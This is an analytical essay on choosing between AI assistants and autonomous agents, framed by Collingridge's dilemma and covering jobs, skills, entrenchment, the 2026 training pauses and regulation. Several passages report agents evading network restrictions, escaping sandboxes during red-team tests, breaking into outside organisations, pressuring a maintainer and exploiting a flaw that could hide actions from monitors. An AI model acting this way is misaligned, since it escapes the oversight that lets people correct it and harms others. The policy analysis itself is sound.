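The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which people wrote comments fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that people approved without a comment held steady at about half, so the number of these approvals rose sharply as the volume of pull requests grew.

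This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring, in ordinary work, the rubber stamping that Feng and colleagues worried about, though someone who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and He and colleagues see no sudden drop in quality. But their measures would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

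### Young workers' jobs

If AI does the simple coding and people check it, companies may want fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such a change in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses, but among people aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

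The 19 per cent gap does not mean that 19 per cent of the jobs disappeared, because it also includes any growth in less exposed occupations. If both groups had started at 100 and employment of young people in less exposed occupations had grown to 110, a 19 per cent gap would put the exposed group at about 89. Growth in the less exposed occupations would then account for nearly half of the difference.

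Whether AI caused the gap is still in dispute. Remote work is another possible explanation, because many of the exposed jobs can be done from home, and companies with remote staff may hire fewer beginners if they find them harder to train. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) still found the decline when they left out occupations suited to remote work. They also found it when they left out technology firms. This weakens the remote-work explanation but doesn't rule it out, because AI was not assigned to occupations at random.

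The timing also raises doubts about whether AI is the cause. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released on November 30 of that year, so it can hardly explain any effects that began before then.

The 2025 version found the declines concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate work rather than augment what people do. Assistants can also automate work, as when a manager replaces a junior analyst's summaries with text from a chat window, so this finding doesn't separate their effects from those of agents. The dates are more helpful, because coding agents began to spread in early 2025 and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already documented the gap by August. If AI did cause the early part of the gap, assistants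 must have caused most of that part.

### Beliefs and emotional support

Assistants act on the world only through what people read and hear from them, so it makes sense to look for their effects in what people think. Soh and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend four days reflecting on their careers, either in conversation with GPT-4o or by writing in a plain online journal. They ran the trial, which *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses further, once with students and once with a national online sample. The chatbot and journal groups covered the same topics in the same order, and the chatbot group finished less committed to their career plans.

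The paper calls the chatbot an agent, but it could only talk, so it was an assistant in the sense used here. It is hard to say whether the effect was bad. Someone with a poor plan ought to become less committed to it, and a conversation with a human adviser might have had the same effect.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned some people personal topics and others impersonal ones, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked. They also asked whether people would turn to an AI or to a human in various situations. The researchers conclude that emotional support from an AI is better only when people choose it, but that it shifts their preferences even when they don't. All participants talked to the chatbot, so the trial cannot show how they would have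 felt without it.

There is less evidence about effects on politics and news. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, summarises a symposium held in Oxford in the summer of 2025, where people discussed personalised propaganda and distorted pictures of public opinion. It describes the evidence about actual effects as "limited and mixed". That description seems fair, though it comes from a report of a discussion and not a review of the research.

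Neither trial included an agent. An agent that handles someone's correspondence might influence that person less, because they read less of what it writes. It might also influence more people, since it can write to them unprompted. In AISI's tests, one agent wrote unprompted to a maintainer and pressed them to accept its code.

None of this means that assistants are more dangerous than agents. Supporters of an assistants-first policy can argue that it lowers the risk of systems acting out of bounds, and perhaps that it gives people a better chance of understanding their own work. But they can't assume that assistants are safe and familiar, because the effects of assistants on skill, young people's jobs and attachment are nearly as uncertain as those of agents.

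### The comparison that is still missing

The most useful trial would compare an agent with the kind of chat assistant people use, on the same model, for months, and in other work as well as programming. The shop could run a small version by randomly assigning half of its customer service staff a system that drafts refunds for them to send, and the other half a system that sends the refunds itself. The owner would count wrong refunds and complaints, then switch both systems off for a day after six months to see what the staff could still do.

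*CentaurEval* (2025) tests people coding alone, people coding with Copilot, and Copilot coding with no human input. The shop could also let the system handle some refunds by itself, to find out how many errors the staff were catching.

Companies are unlikely to learn from their own data whether AI is affecting their employees' skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this problem the stock–formation gap. Controlled experiments can measure whether people are acquiring skills, but only on a small scale. Usage logs cover huge numbers of people, but mainly record them using skills they already have. A company can therefore see a rise in commits within a month, but may not see a loss of skill until today's beginners are reviewing the code. The paper adds that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

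The products also change faster than anyone can study them. The agent that Chen and colleagues tested ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which several generations of models have since replaced. People who work without AI are also getting hard to find. Balepur and colleagues gave even their comparison group a chatbot, partly because participants in such studies use ChatGPT when told not to. Demirer and colleagues took their comparison group from a year earlier because many developers who appear not to use AI now use it privately.

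A trial comparing assistants with agents is still possible because no one would have to give up AI. However, an employer would have to keep half the staff on the assistant long enough to compare the effects. Employers may be reluctant to do this, since the agent got more done on the first day in both student trials.

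## How hard it would now be to change course

An employer who cannot spare half the staff for a trial will be even less willing to give up agents altogether. In the agent's first week, the shop's owner could require a person to approve every refund, and little would change, because the staff still send refunds by hand. Two years later, the agent may be sending 600 refunds a day. At two minutes each, checking them would take 20 hours, a full day's work for two and a half people, and the staff who knew how to do it may have left.

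Collingridge's term for this is control cost, the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that proves mistaken. It excludes the damage the mistake has already done, and it depends on the remedy. If the owner required approval for only the largest refunds, say one in twenty, checking them would take an hour a day. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge used "control" to mean both correcting particular errors and the power of the wider society to change the direction in which a technology develops. A shop that can reverse any wrong refund within the hour may still be unable to do without the agent.

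### What makes change expensive

Entrenchment raises the control cost because more things have to change, as happened when engines and refineries adjusted to lead. Promises can entrench a technology just as machinery can. William Walker's *Entrapment in large technology systems* (2000) studies THORP, a British plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Walker accepts that nobody would take on such a risky project without firm commitments from financiers and the state. But those commitments can sustain an inferior technology long after people should have abandoned it, especially when its producers are close to the government.

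Collingridge thought that competition, which normally gives customers more choice, could also reduce it. If every firm or country expects the same future, they all race to reach it and stop exploring alternatives. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that American politics frames AI as a winner-takes-all race, so betting against it can seem unpatriotic. Something similar could happen among products. If customers compare agents by how long they can work alone, an agent that stops to ask the user will look worse.

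Large projects take years to build and cannot be changed halfway. Collingridge looked for long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Such projects may be cheap to run once they work, but a society that has chosen wrongly waits longer and pays more to change course.

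Expert dogmatism makes people slower to discover that something is wrong. Collingridge thought experts tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the large organisations that commissioned their advice. The problem is worse when one side can pay for far more expertise than the other, or when important facts are kept secret. Both conditions hold for AI agents, since the companies that sell them hold much of the evidence about them. The parallel with Kehoe is imperfect, because in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly called for slower development, which Ethyl's experts never did for lead. But they may still share a blind spot, because they mostly discuss how capable models should become and how fast, and say much less about whether agents are the right thing to build.

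The last obstacle is the hedging circle, which Collingridge described in the energy industry. Planners would rather build too many power stations than too few, because a surplus costs money while a shortage causes blackouts. They therefore forecast generous growth in demand. Once the stations exist, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast seems to have been right.

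Suppose a country uses 100 units of electricity and its planners expect it to need 200 in ten years. If they built little, higher prices and better insulation would hold demand to 140. Instead they build for 200, so electricity is cheap, builders fit electric heating, and demand reaches 190. The forecast was only 5 per cent too high, but 50 of the 90 extra units exist because the planners acted on it. People in homes with electric heating also suffer more in a blackout, so the planners will be even more wary of building too little next time.

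The circle depends on what Collingridge called low variety. When one kind of large power station supplies almost all the power, insulation or small local generators look like the riskier investment, and nobody finds out whether they would have been enough. The forecasts may not be neutral either. Marvel and May point out in *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* that many energy forecasts serve political or social agendas that the forecasters do not necessarily state.

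### Retraining models and changing defaults

Training has most of the features that worried Collingridge. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, with its largest training run so far. The run used more than 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A model's habits are also hard to remove after training. In September an OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions during training, even though the training already penalised such escapes. Instead of restarting that run, OpenAI decided to begin a new one with more measures against the behaviour, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report on the Beijing news site 千龙网.

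The chips are much more flexible than the models. A company could use the same data centre to train a chat assistant or a predictor of the kind Bengio proposes, whereas a nuclear power station cannot be turned into anything else. At the hardware level, changing course would take months of work and a great deal of computing, but a developer would not have to write off its data centres.

Relying on models to supervise and defend against other models is a newer form of entrenchment that may be harder to undo. OpenAI told reporters that Astra was the first model it had trained with other models playing a significant part in supervision. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company says it expects models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. A developer that gave up autonomous agents would then also lose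 some of its protection, though it would face fewer threats.

Default permissions are the quickest thing to change. A developer can make its product ask before spending money, and send the update to every user within days. This slows work, irritates customers and loses sales to rivals whose products don't ask. But another update can remove that requirement just as easily. On 29 September OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on "dots" to Astra's safety documentation. OpenAI describes dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything".

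Developers can also keep an agent as it is and pay for closer supervision. OpenAI's new system inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If they cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity, though an agent can do a lot in that hour. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20 per cent to the computing it monitors, which costs far less than a human reviewer.

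### Work that depends on agents

Customers can usually change a setting in minutes, but changing the work around it takes longer. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Most large companies had therefore not reached that stage, and the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Many companies could probably still retreat without much damage to their earnings, although managers who have announced a programme of agents may not want to.

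The AI companies have gone much further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September Anthropic added that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and its own models made the ratings behind the second.

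If Anthropic returned to assistants, Claude could still draft the 80 per cent of code that engineers do not write by hand, but they would have to approve it as it went along. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes his company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation. If he is right, a leading developer could still work while giving its AI much less autonomy, but he expects AI to help find better ways of training models as early as 2027.

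Data from the software company that He and colleagues studied allow a rough estimate of the time needed to restore human review to its earlier level. People there reviewed about 19 pull requests per developer each month in early 2025 and about 30 in April 2026, but the total grew faster, so the share they reviewed fell. To return to the earlier share, each developer would have to review about nine more a month. At ten minutes each, that is an hour and a half a month, which is surprisingly little. Carefully reading code that nobody on the team wrote could take much longer, and approving every step an agent takes would take longer still.

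Those estimates assume that the company still has people who can do the reviewing. If it has stopped recruiting beginners, hiring and training reviewers again could take years. This is probably the slowest part of the change, and the cost depends on effects on skill and employment that are still very uncertain.

Shared software can be slow to correct even when everyone agrees on the correction. While testing its defences in September, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the root cause since February, before anyone knew the flaw was a security problem. But no new version had come out, so programs that used the released version still had the flaw.

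The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, raises a similar difficulty. Its maintainers could require every connected product to let a person refuse an action, which the 2025 specification recommended but did not require. Changing the text would be easy, but each maker of a model or tool would have to adopt the new version, and a protocol provides no way to check whether the person pressing "approve" has read the request. The protocol also works for assistants, so it does not commit anyone to agents, but it makes it easier to give a model another tool.

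Agents may be harder to remove once they depend on one another. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva warned that connected agents would create interdependencies that people could hardly understand. If the shop's agent orders stock from a supplier's agent, the shop can't go back to approving orders by hand unless the supplier is willing to wait. The researchers described large-scale deployment as a choice, not an inevitability, but thought the time to make that choice safely might soon run out. When they wrote, agents mostly managed calendars, booked flights and reviewed literature.

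### Users, revenue and data centres

Assistants have far more users than agents. In September 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, about one person in seven worldwide. Each of them could stop using it tomorrow, but a government that took it away would annoy many voters. ChatGPT also offers agents, so the figure doesn't show how many people use it only to ask questions.

Agents could replace assistants despite this popularity. After an update, people who are used to a chat window can start delegating tasks in it without learning a new product or moving their data. Switching back to assistants requires people with the time and knowledge to approve what the agent used to do alone. Having many assistant users therefore makes an agents-first course easier but does little to help anyone reverse it later.

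It is harder to say which design brings in more revenue. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Neither figure separates agents from assistants. Agents seem more deeply entrenched in software work, where companies have reorganised around them, but nobody outside the AI companies can yet confirm that agents also bring in more revenue than assistants.

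Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures that the Financial Times compiled and Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter. That was 77 per cent more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. An agent that works for an hour generally uses more computing power than an assistant that answers one question, so companies that own data centres have a reason to prefer agents.

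Hedging against a shortage of computing capacity could reinforce itself. A cloud company may fear running out of capacity more than having too much, so it builds enough for widespread use of agents. It then sets low prices and generous defaults to keep its chips in use, and its customers reorganise their work around agents that are always on. Another shortage would then hurt those customers more, so the company builds even more capacity.

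The evidence so far partly contradicts the hedging circle, in which surplus supply comes before demand. Clubic reported in May that, according to Dario Amodei, Anthropic had planned capacity for tenfold growth in a year, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic had a shortage, and a company that is short of chips has no need to invent uses for them. The circle is more likely to start if growth slows while the data centres ordered in 2026 are still opening. Even then, assistants could use the chips too, so a surplus would encourage agents without ruling out assistants.

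### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted some of their most important work. These interruptions are the closest thing to an experiment on how easily developers can stop.

| Interruption | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, evaluations, customer products |
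| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks | Outside hacking tests and some higher-risk training environments | Other training, customer products |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal tool use for the most capable models | ChatGPT and services for developers |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | No release in October as planned | One product | Existing models; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
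| Anthropic, announced 30 November | At least six weeks, to January | Pretraining of the next flagship model | Smaller research runs |

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for good results, often while it uses tools.

The September pause has ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, before resuming, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used and blocked internet access. It says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

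There is less outside confirmation. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research disclosed several vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, but gives no figure. 100,000 chips standing idle for two weeks would lose 33.6 million chip-hours, worth about $67 million at an assumed $2 an hour. OpenAI takes in that much in less than nine hours at the revenue Axios reported. The chips may not have stood idle at all, since Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training continued. The engineers'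 time and the ground lost to rivals probably mattered more.

To change course, Anthropic had to reassign staff. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work over the summer. For the delay announced in November, it moved dozens of engineers away from improving its models' capabilities and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had caused this delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. Eleven days earlier, the company had listed on the stock exchange after raising $81.3 billion, so it had new shareholders to answer to.

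These results count against the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma. Two companies under intense commercial pressure stopped some of their most valuable work within days, though no law forced them to. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI expects to need further pauses, and the company seems to regard them as a normal part of its work.

But nobody withdrew a product that customers depended on. GPT-6.1 Astra had performed worse in safety tests and never reached the public, so no customer had to rebuild anything when OpenAI held it back. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the Wall Street Journal reported that decision. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company has announced a general halt to releases. The hard part of the dilemma is changing a technology already in wide use,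 as regulators did when they took lead out of petrol that millions of drivers were already buying, and the pauses of 2026 did not test that for agents.

The pauses did not change the developers' direction either. OpenAI published its appendix on dots two days before training resumed, while its most capable models were still on hold inside the company. In Collingridge's terms, the pauses show that developers can correct particular errors, such as a badly sealed sandbox. They are weak evidence that anyone could redirect the industry from agents to assistants, because nobody tried to do so.

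Competition limits how long one company can wait. When Pachocki explained the August pause, he described an "incredible feeling of urgency", partly about preparing for similar developments at other organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Developers have not agreed on a common limit to capability, though on 22 November he proposed that they set one and stay below it until they can monitor models better.

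One measure Pachocki suggests is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of two means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, or perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.5 if these are natural logarithms. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear when the logarithm is between 0.68 and 0.70, near a perplexity of two, though he does not propose that range as the limit.

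Developers use different data, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. A limit on perplexity could also slow both assistants and agents without favouring either, because a model has the same perplexity in a chat window as when it runs a payroll system.

### Legal power over autonomy

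Legislators can change what developers and customers are allowed to do, but usually more slowly than either can change a product. They have also mostly chosen to regulate things other than autonomy. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating it. For uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, it requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop a system. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

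These duties would rarely apply to the shop's refund agent or an ordinary coding agent. Where they do, a level 5 agent with good logs and a working stop button might satisfy them, because the Act requires effective oversight but generally not approval of each action. Legislators can require approval, though, as they did for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most such cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

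The Act also allows the European Commission to restrict or recall a general-purpose model in serious cases. This power applies to the model as a whole, so using it against a model that runs both assistants and agents would remove both from the market. Any government would hesitate to do that because of the 1.2 billion users.

American states have focused on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar law in California require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws may bring *K* forward by making failures public sooner, but they don't let officials require an agent to ask before it acts.

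The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules on approval, but the company would still write those rules.

Amodei's proposed federal law would go further. Companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and a regulator could forbid the release of a model that proved too dangerous. The law would affect autonomy only if the regulator treated letting a model act without approval as a danger in itself.

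Governments have more power than these measures suggest. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, argues that a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly to build it, what safeguards to include and when to release it. But states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic supplies and the companies themselves. A government could refuse to buy agents that spend money without approval, and it could do so before any new AI law is passed.

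Some of the firmest legal limits on autonomy are accidental. Chesterman notes that maritime law long defined a ship as a manned vessel, and that many countries make it an offence to leave a car unattended. Lawmakers wrote these rules assuming that a person would be present, and legislators who want autonomous ships and cars have to change the wording. Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed rules in new legislation can also freeze early assumptions into law. A rule requiring a person to approve every action of an AI system might become as awkward as the rule about unattended cars, but anyone who wanted to remove it would at least have to argue for that in public.

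A narrower rule can avoid some of that trouble. European payment law already requires account holders to confirm their identity for many electronic payments, regardless of what software filled in the form, so it does not need to define an agent. But this rule would not stop an agent from deleting a company's records, and a customer who gives the agent the means to confirm payments removes this check.

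## Whether present knowledge justifies steering early

A shop owner needs little evidence to require approval for large payments, because the rule is easy to follow and people have long known how payments go wrong. But restricting agents across a whole economy would give up much of what they do well, so supporters of that policy have to show that people already know enough to justify the loss.

Their argument needs four premises:

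1. The choice between assistants and agents makes a large difference to the outcome.
2. The choice will be harder to change later than it is now.
3. People know enough to say that assistants are the better direction for the time being.
4. The steering that is actually available would push in that direction.

If all four are true, waiting is a mistake. Rejecting any one of them blocks the argument, though it does not show that agents-first is right.

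### Whether the choice matters and gets harder to change

A critic could accept every complaint about agents and still think the choice between them and assistants matters very little, because the danger comes from how capable a model is. A capable assistant can tell a criminal how to break into a hospital's network, and the criminal can then carry out the steps. Programmers can also lose skills by relying on a chat assistant. A rule about who approves the steps would prevent neither harm.

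That is a good reason not to expect too much from assistants-first. But approval helps when the system itself makes a mistake or acts out of bounds. Nobody asked the agents in OpenAI's tests to attack Hugging Face, and an assistant without tools could not have done it. The choice also affects the benefits, since students in Chen and colleagues' trial got far more tasks right with an agent. The first premise therefore looks sound, but a wrong decision could either cause harm or forgo benefits.

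Control sometimes gets easier with time, contrary to the second premise. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, makes this point in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018), an essay on the Technology Liberation Front blog. He cites an unpublished manuscript in which the economist Tyler Cowen argued that modern transport and communications helped governments grow in the twentieth century. Better monitoring software might likewise make the agents of 2030 easier to supervise than those of 2026.

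Better monitors would help people catch errors, but they would not bring back the staff who used to send refunds by hand. The loss of those staff is a large part of why agents are hard to give up.

Rules can become entrenched as well. Winter and Bullock (2026) warn in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people tend to expect. Thierer cites a 2017 survey in which the consultancy Deloitte found that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated. Some of those regulations may still be right, but an assistants-first law could outlast the reasons for it, especially once companies earn money by helping others comply. The second premise supports assistants-first only if moving from assistants to agents is easier than moving back. That seems likely for products, where an update is enough, but less certain for laws.

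### Permissionless innovation

Thierer mainly disputes the third premise. He describes Collingridge's dilemma as a version of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. In his view, the dilemma also implies a solution, which is to control technologies while they are young. He considers this solution the precautionary principle under another name, and complains that its supporters seldom explain exactly what they would do.

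Thierer prefers permissionless innovation, under which people may generally try out new technologies without asking first. The law deals with harm afterwards, through the courts, product recalls and consumer protection. The R Street Institute says precaution treats a new algorithm as guilty until proven innocent, while permissionless innovation does the reverse. In his book *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer predicts that precaution would bring fewer services, higher prices and slower growth.

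The strongest argument in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) is that people find out how a technology fails mostly by using it, so a rule that prevents its use also prevents that learning. For example, a shop that never lets an agent send a refund won't discover which refunds agents get wrong. A rule against use can also burden everyone because of a harm that never occurs, and still miss a harm that nobody thought of.

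But people learn from a mistake only if they notice it. A wrong refund appears on a bank statement, but none of the Indian organisations that agents entered in 2026 had noticed anything. People must also be able to recover from the mistake. Thierer accepts this, and would allow the strictest controls where harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He puts autonomous weapons in this group.

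Because of the "or", his list literally covers any irreversible harm, even a deleted customer database. He must mean something narrower, since he thinks the vast majority of AI falls outside it. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* gives his test as whether a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat". He wrote the list in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. It is hard to say whether it covers a 2026 agent with access to a company's servers, though it more clearly excludes one that only reorders printer paper.

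Thierer and Collingridge are closer than Thierer suggests. Thierer ends his 2018 essay by expecting society to "muddle through". According to Genus and Stirling, the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who wrote *The science of muddling through*, was a major influence on Collingridge. Thierer and Collingridge both wanted people to learn by trial and error. Thierer trusts innovators to do this if governments leave them alone, while Collingridge feared that large organisations would choose technologies whose errors are too expensive to correct.

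Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, counts permissionless innovation among the habits of mind that hinder democratic control of technology. Under Thierer's default, developers decide first, and the people affected can object mainly through the courts.

In August 2026 Mani Basharzad, a research associate at the Institute of Economic Affairs, argued more bluntly that "we should do nothing about AI" and study its actual effects instead, as quoted in *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* (2026), an opinion piece on the conservative website Townhall. He was answering "We Must Act Now", an open letter signed by economists as different as Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen. The Stanford economist John Cochrane had already replied that AI was visible everywhere except in the statistics on productivity and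 labour.

Cochrane's remark is a fair response to confident forecasts of mass unemployment. But productivity statistics would not record an agent breaking into another company, and Hugging Face had disclosed such a break-in four weeks before the article appeared. Basharzad's advice to wait for data also assumes that the data will arrive while change is still practical, that is, that *K* comes before *C*. According to the dilemma, the data will arrive too late, and this may well be true of slow effects such as lost skills.

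### Whether steering would push the right way

Even if people knew that assistants were the better direction, a government could still write a bad rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, accepts that early legislation is sometimes sensible but argues that, more often, the instinct to legislate "outruns its justification".

Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. The Act required digital audio recorders to block copies of copies, and their makers to pay a royalty. Congress was right that people would copy digital music, but the Act did not cover ordinary computers, which people were soon using to do it. Winter and Bullock judge that the personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost at once.

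California nearly did something similar in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underneath its R1 system, one of the best of its time.

A law about products sold as "agents" could fail in the same way when an update gives a spreadsheet program an agent's abilities. This is another reason to write rules about actions such as payments or deletions instead.

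Supporters of early rules usually cite successes in which the rules came late. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, defend the European Union's AI Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, early enough to prevent harm and flexible enough to allow innovation. They cite aviation, where the risk of a fatal accident fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million. Regulation surely contributed, along with better engines and navigation, but by 1959 people had been flying for more than half a century. They also cite thalidomide, a drug that caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies before Congress required rigorous trials of new medicines. Both cases show that an industry can prosper under strict rules, but not that anyone could have written the right rules beforehand.

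Even a well-written rule may shift AI research to people who take less care. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that in September 2026 President Trump gave a similar reason for rejecting a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

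Companies within a single country face the same problem. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but by mid-November the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz had listed, in *AI #195*, new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and an upgrade to the Chinese model Qwen. If a developer held back its agents for a year, its rivals would probably release several rounds of products in that time.

The objection that limits push activity abroad is stronger against limits on research than against limits on use. If a government requires a person to approve refunds, a shop cannot avoid the rule by processing its refunds abroad, and the government can apply the rule to every AI product sold in the country, wherever the developer trained the model. The rule is harder to enforce when a company downloads a model and builds its own agent, but a bank can still refuse a payment that no person has confirmed.

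Approval rules can also do harm when the people approving lack training or authority. Eguiluz and colleagues warn that such overseers may be worse than none, because they make a decision seem legitimate without checking it.

The last difficulty is political. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill backed by every Democrat would still need up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, also expects the veto to be the main hurdle, and hopes it will keep regulation light.

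Public opinion favours caution about AI in general. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But someone who wants AI to slow down may have no view on whether it should ask before it acts.

Most of the measures that Wiblin thinks could win large majorities also concern things other than autonomy, such as protecting models from theft, export controls on chips, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of incidents. Only his "kill switches" bear directly on autonomy, and even an agent that never asks for approval can have one. The fourth premise is therefore weak if the steering has to come from Congress. It is stronger for developers' default settings, customers' payment rules and government purchasing, which can change without the votes of 67 senators.

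### How much knowledge is enough

People often argue about whether the evidence on agents is "enough" without saying what it should be enough for. An example can help, with invented numbers for how good or bad each outcome is, all things considered.

Assistants-first pays 60. Agents-first pays 100 if agents prove good. If they prove bad, it pays 40 when people manage to correct the mistake later, and −200 when they do not. Let *p* be the chance that agents prove bad, and *q* the chance that correction then works. On average, agents-first pays

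100(1 − *p*) + *p*[40*q* − 200(1 − *q*)] = 100 − *p*(300 − 240*q*)

Assistants-first does better when this is less than 60, which happens when

*p* > 40 / (300 − 240*q*)

So far the example assumes that a society which starts with assistants never changes its mind. Suppose instead that it lets people use agents in a restrained way and watches the results. If agents are in fact good, there is a chance *r* that restrained use shows this, and a later switch to agents then pays 90. That is less than 100 because the society has lost some time. Assistants-first is now worth 60 + 30*r*(1 − *p*), and it wins when

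*p* > (40 − 30*r*) / (300 − 240*q* − 30*r*)

The table gives the smallest chance of agents proving bad that would justify assistants-first.

| Chance that later correction works (*q*) | No later switch | Later switch possible (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 9% |
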